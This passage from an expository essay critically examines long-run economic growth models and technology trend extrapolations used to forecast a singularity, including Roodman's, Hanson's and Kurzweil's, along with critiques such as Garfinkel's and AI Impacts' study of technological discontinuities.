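Kremer tested the first assumption on regions that had been out of contact. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island between Tasmania and mainland Australia. If people are the source of ideas, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by about 1500, when Europeans began to reconnect them. As the model predicts, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, which had farms and cities, then Australia, and then Tasmania, where people had fewer kinds of tools than on the mainland.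 The people of Flinders Island had died out.

This is better evidence for the mechanism than another curve fitted to the world total, because the regions had separate histories. But there are only five regions, and a large landmass also has more plants and animals worth domesticating. A ranking also can't show whether the growth rate rises in proportion to population or much more weakly, and the critical date depends on that.

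### Hanson's growth modes

Using similar data, the economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described world output over two million years as a combination of three successive exponential growth modes, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Gulf News, in *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*, gives rounded doubling times for the world economy of about 250,000 years before agriculture, 900 years after it, and 15 years since the Second World War.

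Growth became about 280 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. If another growth mode follows and the jump is of similar size, the economy will double every three weeks to three months. In a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. His first announcement of the idea, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), had put the doubling time between one month and four years. Two past transitions give little basis for preferring one of these figures over another.

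The timing of the next mode is just as uncertain. Each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred before the next took over. A factor of 250 is about eight doublings, or 120 years at the current pace. Hanson wrote in 1998 that the industrial mode had lasted about a century, which would put the start of the next one around 2020. Placing the start of the industrial mode a few decades earlier or later, or requiring ten doublings instead of eight, shifts that date by a generation.

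Each mode is exponential, but the sequence as a whole has a critical date, as Modis's shrinking gaps between milestones did. Suppose every mode goes through the same number of doublings and is 100 times faster than the last. If the industrial mode lasts 120 years, the next lasts 1.2 years, the one after that about four days, and so on. The total is 120 × 100/99, or just over 121 years, so the critical date comes little more than a year after the industrial mode ends. Hanson stopped at the next mode and did not forecast a critical date, but anyone who treats his pattern as a law must accept one.

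### Roodman's random histories

In 2001 the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted hyperbolic curves to world population and output and found a critical date of 2052, give or take ten years. Population growth was known by then to have peaked around 1970, and they took this as a sign that the world was already moving into a new regime. They wrote that a singularity in a model can "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

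Curve fits like these treat every departure from the curve as an error that has no later effect. In reality, an epidemic that delays an important invention leaves behind a smaller economy, which then grows more slowly. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built a model in which shocks carry forward in this way. David Roodman was then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. In simplified form, his model is

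growth rate of output = sY^B + δ + a random shock,

where Y is world output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, and δ is usually a small rate of decay. The exponent B is Sandberg's φ minus 1: 0 gives exponential growth, 1 gives Kremer's hyperbola, and any value above 0 makes an explosion possible.

Roodman fitted this model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with one figure per decade after 1950, and got B = 0.55, so a doubling of the economy raises the feedback part of the growth rate by 46 percent. He then simulated thousands of futures from 2019. In the median simulation, output becomes infinite in 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Under the model, the probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

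A number that extreme can only describe the model, and Roodman found several ways in which the model is wrong. If it were correct, actual output would fall above and below its median prediction at random. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was progressively higher within the predicted range, and since 1960 it has been progressively lower. The same pattern appeared when he predicted each figure using only earlier data, which amounts to an out-of-sample test. Growth since 1960 has been slower than the model predicted from earlier history.

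The critical date has also moved later as data have been added. When Roodman ended the series in 2000, the median projected date of the explosion was 2031. With data up to 2019, it was 2047, so nineteen more years of data made the projected date sixteen years later.

Roodman doesn't take 2047 as a prediction. His model leaves out the limited flow of energy from the sun and the earth's interior, and it assumes that people go on investing in the same way however strange the economy becomes. In a related simulation, he let economic activity use up natural resources, which ran out as the explosion approached, and output fell to zero. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that output might grow enormously, most plausibly through AI, or might collapse.

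This is a reasonable way to interpret a fitted curve that goes to infinity, but it is a much weaker claim than predicting a date. A model compatible with both a boom and a collapse gives little guidance about which to expect.

### How far the date moves

Nielsen (2018), in *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures*, fitted simple hyperbolas to the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of population and output, and argued that the Industrial Revolution had no effect on the long-run path of growth. His curves have the form 1/(a − kt), which reaches infinity at t = a/k. His published values of a and k put that date at 2045 for population and at 1979 for output, the latter almost thirty years before his data end.

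The table puts these dates together. For Roodman's fits it shows the median.

| Author | Data | Critical date |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population since the time of Christ | 2026 |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population and output | 2052 |
| Nielsen | Population | 2045 |
| Nielsen | Output | 1979 |
| Roodman | Output, 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 2031 |
| Roodman | The same period, with another author's output estimates | 2022 |
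| Roodman | Output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2047 |
| Roodman | Output, 1 million BCE to 2019 | 2041 |
| Roodman | The same, with yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Roodman | Population, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2175 |

The population series gives the latest date because Roodman's data include the slowdown in population growth that von Foerster and colleagues could not have known about. Applying the same method to population and output over the same period gives dates 128 years apart.

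Dropping the figures from before 10,000 BCE moves the projected date only from 2041 to 2047, but it greatly changes the estimated chance that humanity would ever take off. In the fit to the full million years, the chance of never taking off was 98 percent at the start, whereas in the fit that begins in 10,000 BCE, takeoff was almost certain. Roodman prefers the shorter series, partly because language probably changed how technology develops.

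### Where the ancient figures come from

No census exists for 5000 BCE, and estimates of world population become less certain further back in time. Roodman uses error margins that grow from 1 percent in 2000 to 25 percent in 1700, 75 percent in the year 1 and 100 percent in 10,000 BCE. Published estimates for the same date still rarely differ by more than about 30 percent, because authors copy and adjust one another's numbers. For early dates, much of the literature goes back to the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Kremer relied on it, and according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), so did Maddison for the period before 1500. Roodman uses the atlas for population and Maddison for income. When different authors' fits give similar results for ancient growth,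 it is therefore largely because they share this source.

The older numbers are even less reliable. The ecologist Edward Deevey estimated that a million people were alive in 300,000 BCE by multiplying an assumed population density by an assumed inhabited area. Hanson preferred another author's estimate of half a million for an earlier period, but when Roodman redid that author's multiplication, he got 9.65 million. Roodman wrote to the author, who readily supposed that the paper contained an error.

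Output is harder to estimate than population because it also requires an estimate of income per person. Roodman assumes $400 a year, a bare subsistence income, for 10,000 BCE and earlier. His preferred series starts at $1.6 billion, or $400 each for four million people. Maddison's figure for the year 1 is only $467 per person, so nearly all the growth in ancient output comes from growth in estimated population, and the output series is not independent evidence.

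Some of the figures also have a theory of growth built into them. To fill the gaps before 1500, Roodman assumes that income rises when population does, so his series has world income per person falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that average income in Europe rose after the Black Death. The economist Brad De Long, whose series Hanson and others used, took the relationship between income and population growth from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and projected it back a million years. Maddison's later estimates for the first millennium showed a small fall in income, whereas De Long's method had produced a substantial rise. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), by Korotayev and colleagues, models the surplus that people produce above subsistence. It starts from an income of $444 in the year 1 and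 a subsistence level of $400. If subsistence were $420, the starting surplus would be $24 instead of $44.

Roodman tested whether errors in the old figures affect his forecast. Lowering all of them in proportion to their uncertainty, by nearly two-thirds for the earliest, moved the median date to 2050. Raising them by the same proportion moved it to 2043. These changes had little effect because the forecast depends mostly on modern data. But each test shifted all the figures in the same direction, and independent errors could do more to hide an acceleration before 1700 or create a false one.

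### A hyperbola or a few spurts?

The most detailed critique of these forecasts, Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), examines that possible acceleration. Researchers agree that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution. If the hyperbola is right, growth had already been speeding up for thousands of years, and the Industrial Revolution continued the trend. Garfinkel compared this with a phase transition, in which some barrier to growth disappeared and the economy moved once from slow to fast growth. He found almost nothing in the data to favor the hyperbola.

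He first objects to the quality of the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

He then took the figures at face value and estimated how strongly the growth rate of population depends on its size:

growth rate = a × P^b.

Here b corresponds to Roodman's B. Starting in 10,000 BCE and adding one data point at a time, Garfinkel found no statistically significant evidence that b was above 0 until about 1750. With data up to 1700, the plausible range was roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes 0, or exponential growth, and excludes Kremer's value of 1. When he gave more weight to figures that cover longer periods, b was significantly above 0 for most of the series. But that result depended mainly on one data point, the growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, when farming began. Without that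 point, b was not significantly above 0 until about the Industrial Revolution.

Fitting the equation to the whole series, as Kremer did, doesn't establish whether growth was hyperbolic. If a population stayed constant until 1700 and then grew by 2 percent a year, growth would be zero at the original population and 2 percent at every larger one. The regression would therefore give a b above 0, even though the growth rate changed only once and the population never followed a hyperbola.

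Garfinkel also looked at regional population estimates based on the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period. Most show a sharp spurt, which archaeologists often link to intensive farming, followed in many regions by a plateau or decline. This pattern looks more like separate jumps than steady acceleration. Because remains decay and people's habits change, he gave about a one-in-three chance that these data are useless for this purpose.

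Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied with a calculation showing how much the evidence for acceleration depends on the population estimate for the year 1. If population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by about 13,000. Nobody thinks it grew that much, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years implies a hundredfold increase. That is far more believable, so this evidence for acceleration disappears. Given a 75 percent margin of error for the year 1, Christiano accepted that Garfinkel was probably right about this period.

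He did not accept the conclusion. In his view, the period from 10,000 BCE to 1500 provides only about a third of the relevant evidence, and growth clearly accelerated after 1500, where the data are best. Three separate exponentials also have more adjustable parameters than one hyperbola, so they should fit better even if they are wrong. Garfinkel answered that growth after 1500 is consistent with both accounts, because a gradual phase transition would also look like acceleration. The arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, which had little to do with any long-run trend, also boosted population in those centuries.

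Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b equals 1, when any value above 0 leads to infinity. Garfinkel agreed that the criticism was fair. Its effect on his result is limited because the data before 1700 don't establish that b is above 0 either. They also don't rule out Roodman's estimate of b for population, which is about half of Kremer's.

Garfinkel also has historical reasons for preferring a phase transition. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, while China was about as advanced and had about thirty times as many people. If population drives invention, it should have been more likely to begin in China. Earlier economies also depended on plants for energy, as food for workers, feed for animals or wood for fires, and coal removed that limit. Christiano thought China might well have industrialized within a few centuries anyway, which is a short delay on the time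 scale of these models. Roodman's model does allow for a great deal of luck. By Garfinkel's account, about a quarter of its simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE take off before the year 1. However, this much luck also makes the model hard to test against the one history we have.

More recent work on productivity gives some support to the idea of separate spurts. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, increases by roughly equal amounts rather than equal percentages. He also found that these amounts became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found the same pattern across countries. Between spurts, productivity growth therefore slows in percentage terms, whereas hyperbolic growth requires the percentage rate to rise.

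Holden Karnofsky, who had used accelerating growth to argue that this century may be the most important in history, still considered the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. "Ambiguous" seems right for the period before 1500, because a smooth hyperbola, several jumps and a single phase transition can all fit the figures. These have very different implications, and only the hyperbola gives a date for a singularity. Hanson's jumps allow for another at an uncertain time, and Garfinkel himself thought that, after two past jumps, at least one more was more likely than not. If there was instead a single transition, in which growth sped up because coal and science removed particular obstacles, the next acceleration would need its own cause.

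### The missing link since 1960

Kremer's feedback loop failed at the step where higher output leads to more people. The world was getting richer quickly in the 1950s and 1960s, so the model implies that families should have grown or at least stayed large. Instead, the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Demographers call the change from large families and early death to small families and long lives the demographic transition. One common explanation, which Roodman builds into his theoretical model, is that better technology makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each.

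The doomsday equation failed because population stopped responding to output, so output could no longer speed up its own growth by raising population. This explanation is consistent with the idea that people are the source of new technology. Scott Alexander's essay *1960* (2019) describes the singularity as cancelled in 1960.

It also helps to explain why growth in rich countries has been so steady. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, argues in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so steady growth requires ever more people looking for them. In such a model, growth should not accelerate once population no longer rises with output, and he notes that growth has not increased since 1880. But the same model produces faster-than-exponential growth as soon as more output leads to more people again.

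AI could close the loop in a different way: output would pay for computers, computers would produce ideas, and ideas would raise output. A country that becomes twice as rich doesn't get twice as many scientists, because people take decades to raise and educate, and parents don't have children in proportion to national income. But if AI systems could do the scientists' work, the country could spend the extra money on computers and have more research done within months. This is the main reason defenders of the long-run models think the slowdown since 1960 may be temporary.

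An economy could still take off even if new ideas became harder to find. Roodman measures this difficulty with a number that is 0 when past progress neither helps nor hinders further progress and negative when it hinders. From American data for 1930 to 2015 he gets about −3, a steep decline in the returns to research. In his illustrative economy, output feeds back into every input except natural resources. While the number is above about −9, a constant level of output is unstable in that economy, which tends either to take off or to shrink.

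The argument that AI could accelerate growth depends mainly on the condition that output feeds back into nearly every input. If AI does nine-tenths of research work and people must do the rest, the supply of people still limits the pace. No past economy could turn money directly into researchers, so even perfect data on the last 12,000 years would not show whether AI can replace human researchers completely enough to remove that limit. The argument also doesn't require past growth to have been hyperbolic. Even if Garfinkel is right about the past, AI could still cause an acceleration, as coal may have done.

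Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines "explosive growth" as growth in the world economy of more than 30 percent a year. At that rate the economy would double in under three years, compared with the nineteen years it took to double between 2000 and 2019.

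## Technology performance curves and past jumps

If output is to pay for computers that produce ideas, a lot depends on how much computing a dollar buys. Kurzweil, too, said his forecast rests on computing trends rather than lists of milestones. Records for computers and other modern technologies cover only decades, but they consist mostly of actual costs and prices, and there are enough of them to check how well extrapolation has worked.

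### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law was originally a forecast about chips. Gordon Moore, later the chief executive of Intel, expected the number of components on a chip to keep doubling. The doubling time was one year at first and then lengthened to two, according to *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*. Forecasters now use the name for any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time:

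cost = C × e^(−μt)

C is the cost at the start and μ is the rate of decline. If μ is 0.1, the cost falls by about 10 percent a year.

Wright's law replaces time with experience. In 1936, Theodore Wright reported that airplanes became cheaper to build as factories built more of them. In general form, the law is

cost = D × x^(−w),

where x is the number of units produced so far, D is the cost of the first unit, and w measures how much experience helps. Each doubling of x lowers the cost by the same percentage. For rockets, *From Sputnik to Starship* found that a 1 percent increase in the total payload ever launched went with a 0.34 percent fall in the cost per kilogram. That makes w equal to 0.34, so each doubling of the total cut the cost by about 21 percent.

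*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only better ways of manufacturing a fixed design. Later authors applied his formula to whole classes of products, including new designs.

Under Moore's law, a technology's cost falls over time regardless of how much of it people make, whereas under Wright's law it falls only as fast as production accumulates. If Wright's law is right, a slump in sales would slow progress and a boom would speed it up. A forecaster who extends a computing trend over time to 2045 is therefore assuming either that Moore's law holds or that chip production will keep growing at its past rate.

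### Forecasting the past

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared the two laws on cost and production data for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminum, solar panels and beer. They used hindcasting, a kind of out-of-sample test. For each technology, they chose a past year, fitted a curve to the data from before that year, predicted the later costs and measured the errors. They repeated this for every possible starting year.

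Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

They also tried a formula that combines time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well, but its prediction errors were so large and erratic that they dropped it from the comparison. Time and cumulative production could each explain the same decline, so many combinations of the two fitted the past, and most of those combinations produced bad forecasts.

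An earlier author, Devendra Sahal, had explained why the two laws should do about equally well. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, so that x = A × e^(gt). Solving this for time and putting the result into Moore's law gives

cost = constant × x^(−μ/g).

If cost falls exponentially at rate μ, as Moore's law says, and cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, then cost also follows Wright's law with exponent w = μ/g. For example, if μ is 10 percent a year and g is 30 percent, w is one third. Both laws then describe the data equally well. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology they studied.

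The two laws give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes. If that rate fell from 30 percent a year to 5 percent, Moore's law would still predict a 10 percent annual fall in cost, while Wright's law would predict less than 2 percent. But annual production rarely fell much in these data, so they contain few good tests. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that Wright's law did only slightly better. It also found that the two laws usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a forecast is accurate.

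### How fast the errors grow

A forecast also needs a margin of error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one by treating progress as a random walk with drift. Let y be the logarithm of the cost. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

y(this year) = y(last year) + drift + shock

If costs follow a random walk, a shortage that raises the price by 20 percent also raises the starting point for every later year, and the trend continues from there. Forecasters usually fit a trend line to the data instead and assume that costs return to it after a bad year.

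To forecast τ years ahead, take the latest value and add τ times the average yearly change over the past m years. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, and if each has a variance of σ², then τ of them have a variance of σ²τ. The estimated drift is also off, because it is an average of only m noisy changes. Its variance is σ²/m, and the forecast multiplies this error by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ². Adding the two gives

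variance of the error = σ² × (τ + τ²/m).

Forecasters must estimate σ from the same data, which multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 9/7 for ten years of data. Leaving that factor aside, m = 10 gives

- five years ahead: 5 + 25/10 = 7.5
- ten years ahead: 10 + 100/10 = 20

Doubling the horizon makes the variance 2.7 times as large. Ten years ahead, new shocks and error in the estimated drift contribute equally to the variance. Forty years ahead, the shocks contribute 40 and the drift error contributes 160, or four-fifths of the total of 200.

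The price of solar modules, for example, fell by about 10 percent a year, with a σ of 0.15. With ten years of data, the forecast is that the price ten years ahead will be 37 percent of today's. The typical error in the logarithm of the price is 0.15 × √20, or 0.67, which is a factor of about two in either direction.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, making more than 6,000 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because years of faster or slower improvement tend to cluster. Allowing for this clustering increases the forecast error for solar modules from a factor of two to about 2.6.

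People who forecast a singularity want to know when a technology will cross some threshold. Dividing the error in a forecast of log price by the yearly rate of progress converts it roughly into years, so fast progress makes dates easier to forecast even when it makes prices harder to forecast. For solar modules, the error is 0.67/0.10, or nearly seven years. Transistor prices had larger shocks (σ = 0.24) but fell much faster (a drift of −0.50 a year), so the error is only about two years.

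This is the best argument for extrapolating computing trends, and it's a good one for forecasts of ten or twenty years. Kurzweil's 2005 forecast of a singularity in 2045 reached forty years ahead, twice as far as these tests.

### The technologies that are missing

Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if they had at least ten years of cost and production figures with no gaps. A product that companies gave up after six years because it was still too expensive could not qualify. This is survivorship bias, a selection effect in which the cases that lasted are used to represent all the cases that began.

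Suppose 100 new technologies get cheaper for five years, and then 40 of them stall and leave the market. A database that requires ten years of figures will contain only the other 60, all of which kept improving. Someone using the database to forecast a five-year-old technology would conclude that it was sure to keep improving, when the true chance was 60 percent.

Other collections have the same weakness. Christopher Benson and Christopher Magee gathered most of the performance data for *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* by "looking for long series" in reputable sources. That is a sensible way to find usable data, but it favors technologies that kept improving, because people are more likely to keep measuring them.

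Farmer and Lafond made a further selection when they dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, because their costs had not clearly fallen. This suits their question, which is how predictable progress is in technologies that are improving. But they made the selection using each technology's whole history, which nobody forecasting at the time could have known. In the late 1950s, nuclear power and solar cells were both new. The cost of nuclear electricity then doubled or tripled, while the price of solar modules fell by a factor of more than 2,000. For decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

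The basic results hardly changed when Nagy and colleagues removed parts of the data. This is reassuring about the technologies in their data, but it doesn't show how the missing ones would have behaved. Nagy and colleagues hoped that including many data sets would make any biases random, so that they would cancel out, but survivorship bias doesn't cancel out because it makes every series look more dependable.

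Even among the survivors, progress tended to be a little slower than predicted in forecasts made more than about eleven years ahead, although few series were long enough to test this.

Focusing on computing adds another selection effect, because it picks one technology from among the survivors. In the same data, transistor prices fell by about 40 percent a year and the price of American milk by 2 percent. Forecasters have good reason to study chips, since AI runs on them. But people noticed Moore's law because it had already held for so long, and luck usually explains part of any record that stands out in this way.

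### Estimating a ceiling from early data

A fitted S-curve provides an estimate of the ceiling as well as the growth rate. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* notes that a logistic curve has three parameters, so three perfect measurements would determine it. Real measurements contain errors, and early in the curve, small errors greatly change the estimated ceiling.

Modis and Alain Debecker measured how uncertain fitted S-curves are by fitting about 35,000 of them to simulated data with random noise added. According to the rule of thumb in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis 1994), if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the fitted ceiling will be within 20 percent of the true one, with 90 percent confidence.

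Estimates of the ceiling quickly become useless when the data cover less of the curve. In *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19*, Debecker and Modis (2020) returned to the simulations in which the data covered only the first fifth of the curve, and found that a fit with a growth rate 10 percent lower could have a ceiling twice as high.

This follows from the logistic equation. The percentage growth rate is r(1 − N/K), where r is the initial rate, N the current level and K the ceiling. At a fifth of the ceiling, growth has slowed from r to 0.8r. Suppose noise in the early data leads the forecaster to estimate the initial rate as 0.9r. Growth then seems to have slowed by only one-ninth, from 0.9r to 0.8r. The forecaster concludes that the technology is at one-ninth of its ceiling and expects it to grow ninefold, when it will actually grow fivefold. The estimated ceiling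 is 1.8 times the true one.

The same mistake causes a much smaller error halfway up the curve. Growth has fallen to 0.5r by then, so a forecaster who thinks it started at 0.9r will place the technology at 44 percent of its ceiling instead of 50, and overestimate the ceiling by an eighth.

To apply the rule of thumb, a forecaster must know that the data cover half the curve, which requires knowing the ceiling. The simulations also used data that came from a logistic curve, whereas a company's sales may not follow one. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) admits that he has seen excellent fits contradicted by later data.

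He adds that every fitting program tends to flatten the curve too early and too low, so he makes several fits and keeps the one with the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later, which he attributed to bad luck within the expected margin. The same bias may have affected his logistic fit to the milestones, because a curve that levels off too early also reaches its peak rate of change too early.

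Physical knowledge can narrow the range of forecasts. For example, a solar cell cannot convert more than 100% of the sunlight it receives into electricity, a limit that doesn't depend on the performance curve. Nobody has a comparable figure for the total abilities of computers or AI systems.

### Kurzweil's computing forecast after twenty years

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil forecast that the computing capacity of one human brain would cost $1,000 in 2023 and one cent in 2037. The blog A Little Ludwig Goes Long Way lists these forecasts in *Ray Kurzweil -- Moore's law extrapolations* (2004). The first date has passed. For the price to fall by a factor of 100,000 in the fourteen years between the two dates, computing per dollar would have to double about every ten months.

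He expected this because the doubling time had been shrinking. In Scientific American's *merging of mind and machine*, he wrote that computer speed per dollar had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950 and every two years from 1950 to 1966, and was doubling every year by the time he wrote. Other researchers have also found faster-than-exponential improvement over long periods of computing history.

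Kurzweil's later data show a slower pace. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings in about eighteen years, or one every sixteen months. If the doubling time had stayed at a year, the increase would have been about 260,000-fold.

*Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) compares Kurzweil's 2005 book with the data in his 2024 one. The 2005 book forecast that $1,000 would buy around 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2023, which was his estimate for a human brain. In the 2024 data, the figure is about 100 times lower. If computing per dollar doubles every sixteen months, closing that gap would take almost nine years, so $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing around 2032.

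The gap between Kurzweil's forecast and the trend widens with time. He forecast that $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ operations per second in the mid-2040s. If performance at that price continues to double every sixteen months from about 10¹⁴ in 2023, it will reach 10¹⁹ in 2045, a ten-millionth of his forecast, and will not reach 10²⁶ until the 2070s. *Halfway to the Singularity* describes even 10¹⁹ as optimistic and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ as much more likely.

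Kurzweil nevertheless writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". His chart of computing per dollar from 1939 to 2023 looks fairly straight, but its vertical axis covers about eighteen powers of ten, so a hundredfold error takes up only about a ninth of the height. A straight line on a logarithmic chart also means only exponential growth, and the forecasts for the 2040s needed faster growth than that.

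How the points were chosen also matters. The original chart showed "49 famous computing devices" (Kurzweil, 2002, *The future of accelerating intelligence*), while the 2024 version shows the best value achieved to date. A series of records can't go down, and it may follow a few exceptional machines more closely than what most buyers can get. Other measures give a wide range of doubling times.

AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, found in *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) that the price of the cheapest hardware was falling tenfold every ten to sixteen years, compared with every four years over the previous quarter century. AI Impacts also reports a 2008 estimate by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom of a tenfold improvement every 5.6 years. The table converts all these rates into doubling times.

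| Computing per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's rate in Scientific American | 12 months |
| Kurzweil, 2005 to 2023 | 16 months |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, instructions per second | 20 months |
| AI Impacts, the quarter century before 2017 | 14 months |
| AI Impacts, cheapest hardware in 2017 | 3 to 5 years |

Some of the disagreement comes from what people count as the price. For example, the research group Epoch AI prices a graphics processor (GPU) at an eighth of the cost of an eight-GPU server, which includes the equipment connecting the GPUs. *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* defends Kurzweil's curve, arguing that doubling times of two to three years are a poor guide to the future because the curve has held from 1900 to 2023. The essay supports this by adding one recent graphics card to the old plot. One well-chosen card can show that a trend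 among record-setting hardware has continued, but not how fast the price of typical hardware is falling.

The missed forecast weakens Kurzweil's argument from the curve to the date. He still expects human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity around 2045, although the computing that was supposed to produce them is behind his forecast. The miss doesn't imply that AI itself is nine years behind schedule, because nobody trains a leading AI system on $1,000 worth of hardware, and developers who spend billions can make up for a factor of 100 in price.

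Kurzweil's 2045 date also depends on a threshold he chose: the computing capacity produced in a year would be a billion times that of all human brains. *Halfway to the Singularity* notes that he doesn't explain why he chose a billion and not a million or a trillion. At one doubling every sixteen months, choosing a million would make the date about thirteen years earlier.

### Searching history for jumps

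A smooth curve can also fail to predict progress because a technology suddenly jumps above it. The frequency of such jumps in other technologies can help in judging whether AI might make one. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for discontinuities, meaning jumps above a technology's earlier trend.

The researchers began with inventions that seemed abrupt, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. They found candidates through their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. Discover reported that they offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. For each candidate, they chose a measure, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day, and collected historical figures for it.

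The researchers expressed the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In their example, a technology has been improving by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the development came 95 years early. They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to be a definite break from it.

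*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump of ten years or more, and fifteen had at least one large jump. There were 88 jumps in total, 39 of them large. Requiring a clear earlier trend removed most of these. Twelve trends had a jump that was both large and robust, and the paper attributes such jumps to ten events.

Nuclear weapons produced one of the biggest jumps. Chemists had been slowly increasing the energy released per kilogram of explosive, and the first atomic bombs were about 7,000 years ahead of that trend. High-temperature superconductors produced another. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance only below a certain temperature, and the highest such temperature on record had been rising by 0.41 degrees Celsius a year. In 1987, a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen raised the record by more than 50 degrees,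 equal to 140 years of progress at that rate.

### Why these numbers overstate the frequency

About a third of the trends had a large, robust jump, but this doesn't mean that a third of all technologies do. The researchers were looking for jumps, and the people who sent in suggestions were paid to find them, so the sample favors trends with jumps. AI Impacts therefore calls its result a "loose upper bound". The bound is loose partly because the researchers studied some trends for only short periods and could have missed jumps outside them.

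Gradual progress can also look like a sudden jump if nobody recorded the intermediate steps. Two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 seem to have been more than a thousand years ahead of their time, but the researchers thought this might only reflect how little they knew about earlier machines.

Whether a technology jumped can depend on the curve a forecaster expects. With the Royal Navy's largest warships as a guide to earlier ships, the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. The warships themselves had seventeen moderate jumps across two measures of size under the usual linear or exponential assumptions, and none under a hyperbolic one. The growth rate of a hyperbolic trend rises over time, so the trend can account for increases that would otherwise look like jumps.

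Measuring jumps in years also makes them rare in fast-moving fields. If the price of milk falls by 2 percent a year, a product that cuts it to about a seventh is a century ahead of the trend. For computing that doubles every sixteen months, a jump of a century would require a more than 10²²-fold improvement, and even a ten-year jump would require a roughly 180-fold improvement. This helps explain the surprising finding that AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest by a wide margin, was less than ten years ahead of its trend. The evidence for that trend is weak, because the researchers had only the results from 2010 and 2011. They also found no ten-year jump in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018.

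### Jumps that changed little, and changes without a jump

The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built. That trend was almost flat because the pyramids had set a record early and later builders had barely exceeded it. Against the trend in the tallest structure still standing at the time, the tower was only 54 years ahead. It did not greatly change how people lived.

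AI Impacts sorted its measures by how close they come to what people want from a technology. Some describe a single feature, such as height or brightness. Others approximate the purpose of the whole effort, such as how well a treatment works, or its value once costs are included. Thirteen of the sixteen trends in product features had a jump of ten years or more, compared with two of the six that approximate a product's performance. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't choose the trends at random. One plausible reason for the difference is that an engineer can greatly improve one feature by giving up others, while overall value improves only if the gains outweigh the losses.

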